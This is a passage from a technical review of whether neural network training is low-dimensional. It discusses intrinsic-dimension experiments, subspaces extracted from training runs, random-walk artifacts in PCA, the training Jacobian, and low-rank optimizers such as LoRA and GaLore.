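Runs with different initial weights scatter around this path. Predictions vary more along directions with large eigenvalues, but training removes that variation sooner, so over a long run these directions contribute about equally to the scatter. Their number is roughly ln(2αT)/c after T steps. With α = 1 and c = 0.5, it is 9 after 50 steps and 18 after 5,000. Training 100 times longer therefore only doubles the number, whereas it would grow tenfold if the eigenvalues fell like 1/k².

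The dimension therefore depends on how fast the eigenvalues decay, how large the true weights are compared with the initial ones, and how long training lasts. Large true weights lower it most, because the shared path then dominates the scatter. When they are at least about nine times as large as the initial weights, fewer than three dimensions capture 95 percent of the variance over a broad range of training lengths and decay rates. Faster decay doesn't always lower the dimension, because it shrinks the scatter but can also spread the shared path over more components.

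The same equations hold for any fixed kernel, so the analysis applies directly to lazy networks. Its relevance to the CIFAR-10 networks, whose kernels probably changed during training, depends on the observed similarity between linear and deep models. The analysis is also consistent with an exception to the original finding, in which networks that start very far from the usual initializations spread over many dimensions, though their paths later merge with the others.

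### Random subspaces chosen before training

Similar predictions do not determine what happens in weight space. The cleanest way to test whether training needs only a small part of that space is to choose the part at random beforehand. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) did this in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, the paper that introduced the intrinsic dimension. They write the weights as θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is the usual random start and P is a fixed random matrix with d columns. They train only the d numbers in z and increase d until the network reaches 90 percent of the accuracy of a normally trained one.

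| Task | Network | Weights | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |

For the random labels, which leave nothing to generalize, they measured training accuracy instead.

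The number of dimensions needed depends strongly on the task. Balancing a pole took only four, and in *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, ten were enough to match the full network's loss, though training was slower. Adding weights to a network made little difference. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the number of dimensions needed varied by a factor of only 1.33. The number also depends on how well the network suits the data. Scrambling the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way raised the number LeNet needed from 290 to 1,400, because convolutions rely on neighboring pixels being related.

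These figures depend heavily on the 90 percent threshold. When Li, Farkhoor and colleagues required full accuracy, the intrinsic dimension varied widely and sometimes came close to the total number of weights. Araya and colleagues identify a related problem with the exact definition. If the solution set is bounded, a random slice of lower dimension always has some chance of missing it, so the intrinsic dimension equals the total number of weights. They suggest allowing a small error or a small probability of failure.

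Success in a random slice is evidence about the solutions, not the path. But a random slice has the advantage of containing no information about the task, so the d trained numbers must encode everything the network learns.

### Subspaces extracted from an earlier run

Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, used far fewer dimensions by deriving the subspace from an ordinary training run. They trained ResNet8, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and saved its weights after each epoch. Principal component analysis of these snapshots gave 15 directions. They then trained again from the same initial weights, using only the part of each gradient in those directions. The table compares the result with figures they cite for random subspaces.

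| Subspace | Dimensions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (all weights train) | 78,330 | 83.84% |
| Random, fixed | 7,982 | 58.35% |
| Random, redrawn at every step | 7,982 | 70.26% |
| Extracted from an earlier run | 15 | 85.18% |

On CIFAR-100, eleven larger networks trained in 40 dimensions each came close to the accuracy of ordinary training or slightly exceeded it. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 trained in 120 dimensions reached 69.72 percent accuracy, compared with 69.79 percent for ordinary training.

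These results show that a subspace chosen after training contains a good solution, but not that training needs so few directions to find one. The 15 directions contain about 1.2 million entries, all computed from a run in which every weight was free to move, so much of the search for a solution happened before the subspace was chosen. In the extreme case, the straight line from the initial to the final weights would be enough, even for a network trained on random labels.

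Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, prove that discovering a solution can require more of a network than representing it. If the target is the product of the signs of k out of D inputs, a network can represent it with a number of hidden units proportional to k. But finding the right k inputs from noisy gradients can require a much more varied set of initial hidden responses, and the number of responses required grows as a power of D.

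Li, Tan and colleagues extracted a subspace from the first 100 epochs of training DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100, by the end of which accuracy had reached 64.57 percent. Retraining within that subspace reached 76.34 percent, close to the 76.76 percent that ordinary training reached after 200 epochs. The subspace therefore contained much better weights than the first run had reached by epoch 100.

One possible reason is that the ordinary run still had a high learning rate at that point, so its weights fluctuated. The extracted directions keep the main trend and remove much of this noise, an explanation Li, Tan and colleagues also suggest. They always restarted from the same initial weights. Reusing the subspace with different initial weights would better show whether it works for the task in general or only for one run.

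### Random walks also look low-dimensional

Li, Tan and colleagues also report that five principal components captured over 90 percent of the variance in ResNet8's 30 snapshots. This is hardly more than chance would produce, since a random walk with no preferred direction has 89 percent of its variance in the first five components, according to Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula. Any 30 snapshots also span at most 29 dimensions once their average is subtracted, however the weights move.

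Plots of the leading components can mislead in the same way. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove that a long random walk in very many dimensions traces smooth curves when projected onto its principal components. Its position along component k follows a cosine with k half-periods, so plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. They found very similar curves in the middle of ResNet-50's training. The pattern can appear even when steps are larger in some directions than others, as long as the steps vary in many more directions than there are steps.

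The analysis also gives more weight to flat directions of the loss than to steep ones. In a random walk on a bowl-shaped loss, the gradient soon stops the walk from spreading further along steep directions. The walk keeps spreading along flat ones, so after enough steps these account for most of the variance. The principal components of a long run can therefore differ greatly from the dominant subspace of the Hessian.

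The comparison with a random walk weakens the variance figure as evidence, but not the accuracy that Li, Tan and colleagues reached by retraining in the subspace. A subspace taken from a walk unrelated to the loss would be no more useful for training than a random one.

Random walks don't explain the shared surface of predictions either. Mao and colleagues analyzed 2,296 runs together and found that three coordinates explained 76 percent of the stress. For a single random walk with ordinary squared distances, three coordinates would explain 92 percent. But if the runs were independent random walks in a space with enough dimensions, each would spread in its own directions, and three coordinates would explain less than 0.1 percent. The runs must therefore share directions, although some of the sharing comes from their common start and end.

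### Directions that training leaves unchanged

In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis study how the end of training depends on the beginning by computing the derivative of every final weight with respect to every initial weight. The matrix of these derivatives is the training Jacobian, and its singular values measure how much training stretches or shrinks a small change to the initial weights. The kernel theory uses a different Jacobian, that of the network's outputs.

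Belrose and Scherlis trained a network with 64 hidden units and 4,810 weights on small images of digits. About 3,000 of the singular values were almost exactly 1, and the matching singular vectors before and after training were nearly identical. A small change to the initial weights in any of these directions therefore remains almost the same after training. Belrose and Scherlis call the span of these directions the bulk, but it is not the bulk subspace of the Hessian.

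The earlier valley-shaped loss, ½(1000x² + y²), shows the difference if we add a third weight z that doesn't affect the loss. The Hessian's bulk then contains both y and z, so training only within it can still reduce the loss by changing y. Under gradient flow, a change to the initial weights is multiplied by e^{−1000t} along x and e^{−t} along y, but stays the same along z. After a long run, the training Jacobian's bulk therefore contains only z, and training z alone cannot reduce the loss.

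The experiments agree with this picture. When Belrose and Scherlis restricted training to directions in their bulk, it failed unless they used so many directions that some had to come from outside the bulk. Training restricted to the complement of the bulk worked as well as ordinary training. Training also worked when restricted to about 300 of the directions along which it shrinks changes. Moving the trained weights along the bulk hardly affected predictions on test digits but did affect predictions on images of random noise.

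These subspaces also come from a finished run, but Belrose and Scherlis compared them across runs. The bulk stayed similar when they changed the random initial weights or shuffled the labels, but it almost disappeared when they replaced the images with noise. The inputs and the architecture therefore largely determine which directions training leaves unchanged, as the fixed-kernel theory would predict.

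But the network was not simply lazy, because training magnified changes in about 500 directions, some by orders of magnitude, whereas training a linearized network with a stable learning rate and a standard convex loss can't magnify any change. The dimension is also not tiny, since about 1,800 of the 4,810 directions lie outside the bulk.

### Low-rank training of language models

For large language models, most evidence about low-dimensional training comes from methods designed to save memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains a correction to it. According to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026), LoRA is based on the assumption that the change needed for a new task has low rank, so the product of two thin matrices can represent it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

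When LoRA works, a low-rank change is enough for the task. Like success in a random slice, this is evidence about which solutions exist, not about the path unrestricted fine-tuning takes. For simple linear networks, the block theorem gives a reason to expect nearly low-rank changes during ordinary training too, but only if the target has low rank. LoRA also doesn't keep the path in one flat subspace, because the directions spanned by its two thin matrices can change during training.

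GaLore compresses the gradient instead of the weight change. It projects each matrix's gradient onto its r strongest left singular vectors, runs Adam on the result, and maps the step back to the full matrix. It recomputes the singular vectors at fixed intervals. Adam normally stores two running averages for every weight, so with r = 128 and a matrix of 2,048 rows, GaLore cuts this storage to one sixteenth, not counting the projection matrix. If the singular vectors never changed, the total weight change would have rank at most 128, but it could reach full rank after 16 sets of vectors if each set were perpendicular to all the earlier ones. GaLore's success is therefore compatible with a path that spans many dimensions.

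Researchers disagree about how much the subspace turns. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ori*, trained a 60-million-parameter language model with ordinary Adam and compared the leading gradient subspaces ten steps apart. The overlap, measured as the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces, settled between 0.55 and 0.75 for ranks 8, 32 and 128. This is well above the value for random subspaces, so they describe the subspace as drifting slowly.

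Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, argues that beyond a small core there is no well-defined subspace that could drift. Thomas compared subspaces estimated from two halves of the same batch, with no training in between. For a 160-million-parameter model at rank 128, they were 0.725 of the maximum distance apart. Estimates separated by a full interval between GaLore's updates were only slightly farther apart, at 0.742, so most of the apparent turning came from the choice of training examples. Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible. Within the same model family, that number fell from about 50 at 70 million parameters to 21 at 6.9 billion.

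The two studies measure distance differently, but this explains only part of their disagreement. Thomas's distance of 0.725 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.47, so on Luo and colleagues' measure it would lie between 0.22 and 0.47, still below their values. Differences in models and batches may explain the rest. An overlap between different steps reflects both real drift and sampling noise, so Thomas's comparison at a single step is the better test of whether a stable subspace exists.

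The gradient's singular values explain why most of the 128 directions are unstable. Half of the squared gradient lies in the top few to about 20 directions, and the singular values decline smoothly after that. The 128th is only about 0.5 percent larger than the 129th, so a slightly different batch can easily change which directions are in the top 128.

Much of the gradient's long tail of weaker directions is real signal, so more data would not remove it all. If these directions were only noise, averaging 64 gradients would shrink their singular values by a factor of 8, but Thomas found that they shrank by a factor of only 2.5 to 4. The strong core fits Gur-Ari and colleagues' observation of a small gradient subspace, but a language model's gradient also has many weaker components that matter.

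GaLore can work without a stable subspace because it doesn't matter much which of the weaker directions it keeps. In a billion-parameter model, GaLore retained 67 to 73 percent of the squared gradient throughout training, even though each new subspace was almost perpendicular to the last. *Optimal low-rank stochastic gradient estimation for LLM training* (2026) finds that even randomly sampled projections can match the accuracy of full gradient estimates if the gradient's effective rank is low.

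But changing the subspace causes a problem, because Adam's averages still refer to the old directions. Thomas trained the billion-parameter model for 40,000 steps and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. GaLore reached 22.1 and LDAdam reached 18.7. LDAdam is a related method that converts the averages to the new directions and carries forward what the projection discards. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Thomas also tried to steady the subspace by averaging it over about 10,000 steps, but it still turned by 84 percent of the maximum at each update, and perplexity hardly changed.

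The projection itself also hurts performance. When Luo and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model with a rank of 128 out of 2,048, earlier low-rank optimizers did worse than full-rank Adam. Their own method, which updates the subspace frequently, closed at most 69.3 percent of the gap. *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* also describes Fira, a method that rescales low-rank updates to recover the behavior of full-rank training.
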